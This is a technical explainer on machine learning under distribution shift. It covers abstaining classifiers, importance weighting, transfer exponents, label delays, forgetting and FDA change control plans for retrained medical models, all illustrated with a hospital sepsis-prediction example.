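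### A test with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. On new lower-case letters, the random forest had an error rate of 3.6 per cent and the neural network 1.3 per cent. The researchers then built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set were capitals. For the rest of the second, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, slightly changing a single pixel in each.

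For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from training data alone:

| Images | Share rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Half repeated mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet made few errors on the test set with capital letters but failed on the one with repeated mistakes. Any method that decides what to reject before seeing the batch has this weakness, because an adversary only has to find one input that the method accepts and misclassifies, then repeat it.

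Goldwasser and colleagues' own method was a simplified version of Rejectron with a single round. It trained a second classifier to tell the unlabelled test images from the training images, and rejected the images that most clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the test images it accepted. The experiment therefore supports the basic idea, but it did not test the algorithm in the proof.

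### When the model rejects everyone

The guarantee limits rejections in deployment only indirectly:

$$\text{rej}_{de} \le \text{rej}_{tr} + \text{TV}, \qquad \text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \int \big| p_{tr}(x) - p_{de}(x) \big|\, dx.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the sepsis example it is 1/2, so the model may reject slightly more than half of the deployed patients. For a model trained on adults and used only on children, the bound permits rejecting every patient.

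The bound can also be too pessimistic. If all new patients are aged 20 to 40, TV is again 1/2, but the density ratio is never above 2. A second bound then guarantees that the model rejects at most $2\,\text{rej}_{tr}$ of the new patients. In the original example, the same bound limits rejections among patients aged 40 to 60, whose density ratio is 1.

Noisy labels weaken the guarantee considerably. Age and blood values do not determine exactly who gets sepsis, so no rule in the class will be perfect. If the best rule has an error of up to $\eta$ in both populations, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can always keep the sum of its error and rejection rates below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. If $\eta$ is 2 per cent, this bound is 5 per cent.

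They also warn that a model may abstain more often for some groups than for others. Their example is software that classifies gender from photographs of faces, which earlier research had found to be highly inaccurate for dark-skinned people, probably because of unrepresentative training data. They say that developers should collect more diverse data or not use machine learning at all, rather than use PQ learning, because uneven rejections can also cause harm. The option to abstain might also give developers an excuse not to collect representative data. A hospital whose model abstains on all older patients has the same problem, and a low rejection rate on patients like those in the training data would not reveal it.

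### A price for each abstention

A hospital may care less about two separate limits than about total cost. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed price $\alpha$ for each abstention, where an error costs 1. If the model abstains on input $x_i$ with probability $a_i$, its average cost is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ a_i\, \alpha + (1 - a_i)\, \ell\big(f(x_i), h(x_i)\big) \Big].$$

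The true rule $f$ is unknown, so the algorithm chooses the $a_i$ that minimise the worst-case cost over all rules in the class that fit the training labels. In the interval example without any training cases, it would abstain on the crowd over 60 and predict "healthy" in the small gaps, because the interval can be in only one of them.

For classification, the expected cost is at most

$$\alpha\, \text{TV} + \frac{2d \log_2 (3n)}{n}.$$

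With intervals, 10,000 records of each kind, a TV of 1/2 and abstentions counted as a tenth of an error, the bound is 5.6 per cent. A model that had to predict for every patient could not guarantee an error below 25 per cent. The second term shrinks like $d/n$, as in ordinary learning, because the algorithm does not have to limit rejections of training-like patients separately. This is consistent with the lower bound for PQ learning because TV is 0.995 in the example with 400 kinds of patient, so a guarantee that weighs abstentions against errors allows the model to abstain on nearly everyone.

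Penalising abstentions also works for predicting numbers. For linear regression with squared error, Kalai and Kanade prove a bound of $\alpha\,\text{TV}$ plus a term of order $\log n / \sqrt{n}$. The difficult step is finding the linear model that fits the training data and differs most from $h$ on the new inputs. This problem is not convex, so ordinary optimisation could get stuck at a poor solution, but efficient algorithms exist for problems of this form.

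### The cost of finding a rival

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset, even one with contradictory labels. For many simple classes of classifiers, no efficient procedure is known. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) show that PQ learning can be done with a weaker tool, a reliable learner, which tolerates noise but must make almost no errors of one kind, such as false alarms.

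The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first splits the inputs by the label that $h$ predicts. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a reliable learner to select deployment inputs but not training inputs, and rejects whatever the learner selects. The split matters for classes such as straight boundaries through the origin. If the training inputs are two opposite points $u$ and $-u$, and deployment adds $v$ and $-v$, no such boundary puts both new points on one side and both old points on the other. After the split, each part contains one old point and one new point, which a boundary can separate.

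Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning is therefore exactly as hard as reliable learning, and probably harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, rules of the form "ill if all of these signs are present", are easy to learn from clean labels, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules of the form "ill if any of several such combinations is present". PQ learning does seem easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Parity rules, which depend on whether the number of signs present is odd or even, are efficiently PQ-learnable, but several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of learning them from noisy labels.

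### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

The computation can be easier if the learner makes just one decision for the whole deployment. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) let it either reject the deployment or accept it and return a classifier. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$.
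- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

One of their algorithms compares the two populations' moments, which are averages of products of features. If the features are age and creatinine, the moments up to degree 2 are the averages of age, creatinine, their squares and their product. If any moment up to degree $k$ differs too much, the algorithm rejects the deployment. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and predicts from the polynomial's sign.

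This works if one polynomial lies above the true rule, another lies below it, and the two are close on average in training. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the moments in training and deployment match up to a high enough degree, polynomials that are close in training are also close in deployment, and the fitted polynomial predicts well in both. The test checks only for differences that matter to rules of the assumed kind, not for overlap.

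The running time grows like $p^{O(k)}$, where $p$ is the number of features. With 100 features there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4, so the method is feasible only for small $k$. Klivans and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for linear classifiers, combinations of a few linear classifiers, and decision trees, when the training inputs are normally distributed or consist of independent yes-or-no features.

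Some other classes require exponential time. One is the class of monotone rules on yes-or-no features, under which adding a warning sign never changes the label from ill to healthy. Another is the class of convex regions under normally distributed inputs. Ordinary learning takes time of roughly $2^{\sqrt{p}}$ for these classes, but any learner with the two guarantees needs time of order $2^{cp}$ for some constant $c$. With 100 features and $c = 1$, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps, while learning with the guarantees takes about $10^{30}$. Monotonicity helped bound the risk past age 60 earlier, but it does not by itself make a deployment easy to certify.

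### Tolerating small shifts

Completeness only requires the learner to accept when the two distributions are identical, which hardly ever happens in a hospital. The mix of patients changes a little with the seasons and with whom local doctors refer. A moment test can react to even smaller changes. Suppose a standardised laboratory value is normally distributed, so that its fourth moment is 3. If one patient in 10,000 has a mistyped value of 20, TV is about 0.0001, but the fourth moment rises by $20^4/10{,}000 = 16$, to 19, and the test would reject the entire deployment.

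Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, require the learner to accept whenever TV is at most a chosen tolerance $\theta$, but allow its error to rise to $O(\lambda) + 2\theta + \varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best shared classifier, as in the adaptation bound. Their learner also accepts, with high probability, any deployment whose density ratio never exceeds 2, such as a change from patients aged 20 to 60 to patients aged 20 to 40.

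The algorithm now checks only that no squared polynomial has a much larger average in deployment than in training, rather than requiring moments to match. If one does, the algorithm removes the inputs where that polynomial is extreme, provided such values are much rarer in training, and repeats the check. In the example, it would remove the patient with a value of 20 and keep the rest.

The same procedure can reject individual inputs, and it gave the first PQ learners with running time not exponential in the number of features for several basic classes. If the learner may reject a share $\eta$ of training-like inputs, its error on accepted inputs is at most $O(\lambda/\eta) + \varepsilon$. When no rule fits both populations well, $\lambda$ is large, so the limit on errors is weak if the rejection rate is low.

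### An agent that must decide when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, in settings where each action affects what happens next. Suppose an agent learns to treat sepsis from intensive-care records that include each patient's condition and every dose the expert gave. It will then be used at a new hospital, whose records show how patients' conditions changed under the expert's treatment, but not the doses. The agent should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

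The SeqRejectron algorithm selects a base policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches all the recorded doses, and a small set of other policies that also match them, called validators. The agent follows the base policy until any validator would choose a different action, then stops.

A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. If 20 policies are drawn at random from the same distribution over those that match the records, then for any given patient, the chance that a particular one disagrees with the base policy before all the others do is at most 1 in 20. If that policy is the challenger and the other 19 are validators, the validators stop the agent too late at most 5 per cent of the time. A result from game theory extends this bound from randomly drawn challengers to every fixed challenger, including the unknown expert.

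The number of validators doesn't depend on how many steps a treatment has. Running Rejectron separately at every step would multiply the number of records needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for 100 steps. With SeqRejectron, both the stopping rate in training and the excess cost before stopping, as a fraction of the maximum total cost, shrink like $\sqrt{\log |\Pi| / n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded treatments of each kind and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class.

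This guarantee covers only the costs before the agent stops, so it would not include later harm from an earlier dose. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse the case where the expert takes over, and compare the total cost with that of the expert acting throughout. Experts who sometimes choose at random are harder to imitate. The number of labelled records must then grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and there is no known efficient way to run the algorithm with standard training software.

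### Distance from deep networks

Like Detectron, Rejectron fails if its rivals are large neural networks that can memorise contradictions for any batch, because it would then reject the whole batch even without a shift. Stopping the search early avoids this, but the proof no longer holds because it requires the search to include the true rule.

The efficient algorithms are instead limited to a simple class of rules and, as Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan acknowledge, to a few kinds of training distribution, such as normally distributed inputs. Hospital records and photographs do not meet these conditions. Developers can use neural networks in Rejectron, Slice-and-Dice or the priced version, but training is not guaranteed to find the required rival.

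Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs may be enough in some applications. For the hospital, such a classifier would quickly learn to reject patients over 60. The hospital can measure how many patients it rejects in each population, and in each age group, without new labels. It needs patients' outcomes to find out how often the model is wrong about those it accepts.

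## Retraining once labels from the new region exist

Eventually the hospital learns what happened to some of its patients over 60. Developers call several procedures "retraining", but only one of them uses those outcomes.

Refitting a model to the old records may change its prediction for a 75-year-old, but it adds no evidence about older patients. Training on the model's own predictions reinforces its guesses, as test-time adaptation can. Only training on observed outcomes from patients over 60 can correct its errors for that age group. A pipeline that retrains monthly on "the latest data" may be doing any of these, depending on where its labels come from.

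### Splitting a small labelled sample

Suppose the hospital follows up a random sample of 100 deployed patients, about 50 of them over 60. That is too few to train a good model from scratch, and the 10,000 old records still contain useful information about patients aged 40 to 60. Fang and colleagues, who proved that plain weighting ignores the risk outside the training support, propose generalised importance weighting to combine the two sources. Let $\alpha$ be the share of deployed patients inside the training support, and let $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ be the deployment distributions inside and outside it. The risk is then

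$$R(f) = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[w_{in}(x,y)\, \ell(f(x),y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{out}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad w_{in}(x,y) = \frac{p_{in}(x,y)}{p_{tr}(x,y)}.$$

Only the first term, which uses the old records, needs weights. The second uses the new labels directly. In the sepsis example, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and $w_{in}$ is 2 for ages 40 to 60 and 0 below 40. With the earlier error rates of 5 and 40 per cent, the first term is ½ × ½ × 2 × 5% = 2.5% and the second is ½ × 40% = 20%. They add up to the true error of 22.5 per cent.

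Fang and colleagues' own formula has the ordinary density ratio in place of $w_{in}$. Read literally, it counts the share $\alpha$ twice, and the first term in the example would be only 1.25 per cent. Their algorithm avoids the problem because it estimates the weights from the in-training part of the sample alone:

1. Train a network briefly on the old data and use it to turn every input into features.
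2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features, and use its score to split the labelled deployment sample into an in-training and an out-of-training part.
3. Estimate $\alpha$ as the share of the sample in the first part.
4. Train the network. At each step, weight the old examples so that their losses match those of the in-training part, and add the out-of-training part directly to the training data.

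Because the sample has labels, the weights can depend on the label as well as the input. The method can therefore also correct a concept shift inside the training support, which weights based on inputs alone cannot do.

The hospital could split its sample at age 60 instead of using the support vector machine. Each labelled patient over 60 would then count as much in training as 100 earlier records of patients aged 40 to 60, so a flexible model could easily memorise the 50 patients over 60.

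### Results with a few labelled images

The method's tests use the three image tasks on which ordinary and relative weights did poorly. The labelled deployment sample had two images per digit in the digit tasks and ten per class in the object task. In the odd-or-even task, eight of the 20 labelled images showed the digits 0 to 3, which the training data covered, and twelve showed the digits 4 to 9, which were missing from it. In the object task, 600 of the 1,000 labelled images came from classes missing from the training data.

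| Training method | Odd or even digit | Coloured digits | 20 object groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labelled images only | 78.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Old images first, then only new ones | 88.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| Ordinary importance weighting | 80.5% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| CCSA | 94.4% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| Generalised importance weighting | 95.2% | 93.9% | 59.7% |

CCSA also uses the new labels, training the network to produce similar features for images of the same class across both populations, and different features for images of different classes. It did slightly better than generalised weighting on the object groups but much worse on the coloured digits. The competing methods that had trained on the red digits put most of their weight on the red colour channel, which helps to explain why they had trouble with green and blue digits.

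Twelve labelled images thus improved the result on the first task by almost 15 percentage points, while 600 improved it by only 4 on the third. Handwritten sevens look much alike, and the researchers added variety by randomly rotating and shifting the images. Ten photographs of otters probably cover far less of how otters can look.

The tests provide limited evidence about the weighting itself. In all three tasks, the old images were distributed the same way as the in-training part of the deployment data, so the correct weight for every old image was 1. The gains must come mostly from training on the new images and giving them a large share of the loss. The comparison has no baseline that simply pools old and new images in those proportions, and such a baseline might have done about as well.

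The weights mattered when the researchers gave 40 per cent of the training images a wrong label. Generalised weighting still reached 93.7 per cent on the odd-or-even task, while CCSA dropped to 89.8. Generalised weighting also did clearly best when some classes were much rarer in training than in deployment, but for those tests the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 without splitting the sample.

### When the split is wrong

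In the tests without label noise, the support vector machine's scores formed two separate peaks, so nearly any threshold would have given the right split. To see what errors would do, Fang and colleagues moved some labelled images to the wrong part at random. These are the accuracies on the odd-or-even task with 20 per cent wrong training labels:

| Share of images moved | Out-of-training images treated as in-training | In-training images treated as out-of-training |
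|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

Mistaking an out-of-training image for an in-training one is the worse error, because the method uses in-training images only to set weights. A seven misplaced in this way never enters the training data, and if all the sevens were misplaced, the method would be ordinary importance weighting. The opposite error adds a few familiar images to the training data, which does little harm. It mattered somewhat more when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell from 93.7 to 90.5 per cent. A hospital in doubt about a patient should therefore classify her as out-of-training. A network whose features hide the age gap would cause the first, more damaging error.

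Fang and colleagues list three limitations. The labelled sample must come from exactly the deployment distribution, and it must not be very small. The out-of-training examples also serve as both training and validation data, which can make the model look better in the new region than it is.

### Known shares in place of individual labels

Sometimes an organisation knows how common an outcome is in a group without knowing who had it. Suppose 80 per cent of the patients on one ward have sepsis and 20 per cent on another, and that septic patients are alike on both wards, as are the others. If the average lactate is 3.4 on the first ward and 1.6 on the second, the average among septic patients is

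$$\frac{0.8 \times 3.4 - 0.2 \times 1.6}{0.8 - 0.2} = 4.$$

The same calculation works for a model's average loss, so developers can estimate and minimise the risk without individual labels. Researchers call this unlabelled-unlabelled learning. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) extends it to shifted data. The method needs two large groups from training and two small ones from deployment, all with known shares. It minimises a weighted sum of the risk on the deployment groups and the importance-weighted risk on the training groups.

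This does not contradict the proof with two opposite rules, because the shares are information about labels. If the shares differ enough between two groups of older patients, they make it possible to tell the two rules apart.

In the tests with a support shift, only some classes occurred in both populations. For MNIST, the task was again to classify digits as odd or even, but the training data contained the digits 0 to 5 and the deployment data 4 to 9. Each training group had 2,500 images and each deployment group had 50 to 150, plus another 100 for tuning.

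| Data used | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training groups only | 58.8% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Deployment groups only | 74.2% | 95.3% | 69.3% |
| Both, without importance weights | 73.9% | 95.5% | 82.8% |
| Both, with importance weights | 74.8% | 96.2% | 82.9% |

The weights added less than 1 percentage point on each dataset, and on CIFAR-10 a baseline that aligns features did slightly better, at 83.1 per cent. On MNIST, where four of the six deployment digits were new, nearly all of the improvement over the old data came from the small deployment groups. Most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the old data, where the task was to tell animals from vehicles and only frogs, horses and trucks were new in deployment.

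The method also depends on accurate shares. With true shares of 70 and 30 per cent, random errors of almost 20 points in each share reduced accuracy from 84.0 to 76.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7 to 69.7 on MNIST.

### How much the old data are still worth

Old records lose their value gradually as overlap gets thinner. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a number they call the transfer exponent. Let $B(x,r)$ be the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, on a scale where the largest distance is 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

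$$P_{tr}\big(B(x,r)\big) \ge C\, r^{\gamma}\, P_{de}\big(B(x,r)\big)$$

for essentially every deployment input $x$ and every $r$. It describes how quickly training patients become scarce, relative to deployed ones, as we look at smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. If the density ratio has an upper limit, $\gamma$ is 0. Suppose instead that the training data reach age 80 but thin out in proportion to the distance from 80, while deployed patients are evenly spread. Within $r$ of age 80, the share of training patients then shrinks like $r^2$ and that of deployed patients like $r$, so $\gamma$ is 1.

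$\gamma$ is infinite if part of the deployment support lies outside the training support. In the case of a 75-year-old, a small enough neighbourhood contains deployed patients but no training patients. $\gamma$ can also be infinite under overlap, if the training density falls to zero faster than any power of the distance.

Suppose that covariate shift holds, the risk changes at a limited rate, and deployed patients are spread fairly evenly over $d$ dimensions. With $n_{tr}$ old labels and $n_{de}$ new ones, the best excess error that any method can guarantee, compared with a perfect knowledge of the risk, is of order

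$$\Big(n_{tr}^{\,(d+2)/(d+2+\gamma)} + n_{de}\Big)^{-(1+b)/(d+2)}.$$

The number $b \ge 0$ is larger when fewer patients have a risk near 50 per cent, where the right prediction is hardest to determine. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier achieves this rate and that, when $b \le d$, no method can beat it by more than a constant factor. This limit holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so unlimited unlabelled records would not improve the rate.

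The first term in the brackets shows roughly how many new labels the old data can replace. For 10,000 old records and one input variable, ignoring constants, it comes to:

| Transfer exponent $\gamma$ | New labels that the old data can replace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 |
| infinite | 1 |

The last row is too pessimistic for the hospital, since its old records remain useful up to age 60. Kpotufe and Martinet therefore also consider the case where a share $\varepsilon$ of deployed inputs lacks coverage. The bound then uses the exponent for the covered inputs and gains a second term, of order

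$$\min\Big\{\varepsilon,\; (1+n_{de})^{-(1+b)/(d+2)}\Big\}.$$

The second term doesn't contain $n_{tr}$, so a million more records of patients under 60 would reduce only the first. In the worst case, with $b = 0$, halving the second term takes 8 times as many new labels with one variable and 1,024 times as many with eight. A hospital that can justify assuming that risk follows a simple curve past age 60 would need far fewer new labels.

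Labels are expensive, so it matters which patients the hospital follows up. Kpotufe and Martinet build on a procedure by Berlind and Urner. In their method, the hospital requests a label for a new patient only if fewer than half of her nearest neighbours, among old and new patients together, are already in the labelled set. The resulting classifier achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the value of $\gamma$. In the sepsis example, most of the requested labels would be for patients over 60.

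### Thirty correct predictions

A retrained model also needs testing on older patients whom the developers did not use for training. Suppose it gets all 30 of them right. If its true error rate were 10 per cent, it would still do so with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. The highest error rate that 30 correct predictions do not rule out at 95 per cent confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

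To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the hospital would need 299 correct predictions without a mistake.

The error rate is also a weak measure when the outcome is rare. If 8 per cent of older patients have sepsis, there is an 8 per cent chance that none of the 30 test patients has it, in which case a model that never predicts sepsis gets all 30 right. The hospital therefore has to count the septic patients in its test. It also has to draw the 30 at random from everyone over 60, because 30 patients aged 61 would show very little about those aged 75.

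### Labels that arrive late or never

The first labels to arrive can be misleading because some outcomes take longer than others. Suppose a model predicts the length of stay in intensive care, and that half of the older patients stay 4 days and half stay 20. If the hospital retrains 20 days after the first of them arrived, almost all those who have left are short-stay patients. Their labels average about 4 days, although the true average is 12. The hospital can avoid this by training only on patients admitted at least 20 days ago, leaving out more recent patients even if they have already left. The training data will then always be at least 20 days old, which matters if the patients are still changing.

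Other labels never arrive because the hospital tests for an outcome only in patients the model flags. Suppose 110 of 1,000 patients over 60 have sepsis. The model flags 100 patients for a blood test, which finds 30 cases, and the other 80 cases are among the 900 patients nobody tests. If the database records untested patients as healthy, the apparent risk is 3 per cent instead of 11, and a model retrained on these labels will probably flag even fewer patients. Dropping the untested patients instead gives an apparent risk of 30 per cent, which is too high.

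Off-policy evaluation has the same problem with decisions that were never tried. More data of the same kind will not fix it, but testing a random tenth of the unflagged patients would. The 90 extra tests would find about 8 cases, and counting each of these ten times gives an estimated total of 30 + 80 = 110 cases. Acting on a prediction can also change the label itself. If a flagged patient gets antibiotics early and never develops sepsis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

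### Forgetting the younger patients

Training a model further on new patients can make it less accurate for the patients it was first trained on. Suppose the log-odds of sepsis rise by 0.08 a year up to age 60 and then stay constant, at a risk of 8 per cent. If a logistic regression on age continues training only on patients over 60, it will eventually predict 8 per cent at every age, even for a 30-year-old whose true risk is about 0.8 per cent, because the new data include no younger patients to correct the error.

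In the object-group task in Fang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on the old images and then only on the 1,000 new ones was right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for importance weighting, which used the new images only to set weights. Forgetting could explain the difference, but so could overfitting to the small new sample. Separate accuracies for old and new classes would help distinguish the two, but the published comparison gives only overall accuracy.

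Keeping old records in the training data, as generalised weighting does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the sepsis example, patients under 40 have a weight of zero, so nothing in training keeps the model accurate for them if they come back. The developers can give these records a small positive weight, though the model will then fit current patients somewhat less well. Either way, they should test each new version separately in every age group it may be used for.

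### Approval of the new version

If the sepsis model is a regulated medical device, its manufacturer may also need permission to change it. In the United States, manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the application to market the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new submission for each. FDA announced the first final version of this guidance on 4 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and the current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the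 National Law Review.

In the 2024 version, the FDA divided the protocol for modifications into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A manufacturer could use the protocol to commit in advance to a minimum number of labelled patients over 60, a test in each age group and a maximum error rate.

FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of specifically described modifications in a plan. Changes outside the plan still need a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan for yearly retraining on patients aged 20 to 60 would therefore probably not cover an extension to age 80. If the manufacturer had not expected older patients, the hospital may have to wait for a review even after it has collected enough labels.

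### Care while the labels accumulate

Until a new version is ready, the safest way to use the old one is to restrict it to patients aged 20 to 60 and have clinicians assess everyone older. The software should display the reason for a missing prediction, since a message such as "no training patients over 60" is more useful than a blank field and much safer than a plausible prediction of 2.5 per cent. It could also show the earlier range of 8 to 17 per cent for a 75-year-old, if clinicians accept the assumptions behind it. A risk score that other hospitals developed on older patients may be better still, provided it is accurate for local older patients.

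This arrangement can also produce better labels, because the decision to test no longer depends on the model when clinicians assess every patient over 60. Clinicians may still skip tests for patients who look well. Developers can run the retrained model without showing staff its predictions, then compare those predictions with the outcomes. Because the predictions cannot influence treatment, they cannot prompt early antibiotics that would make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. The drawback is that clinicians have to manage without the model for half of the hospital's patients.
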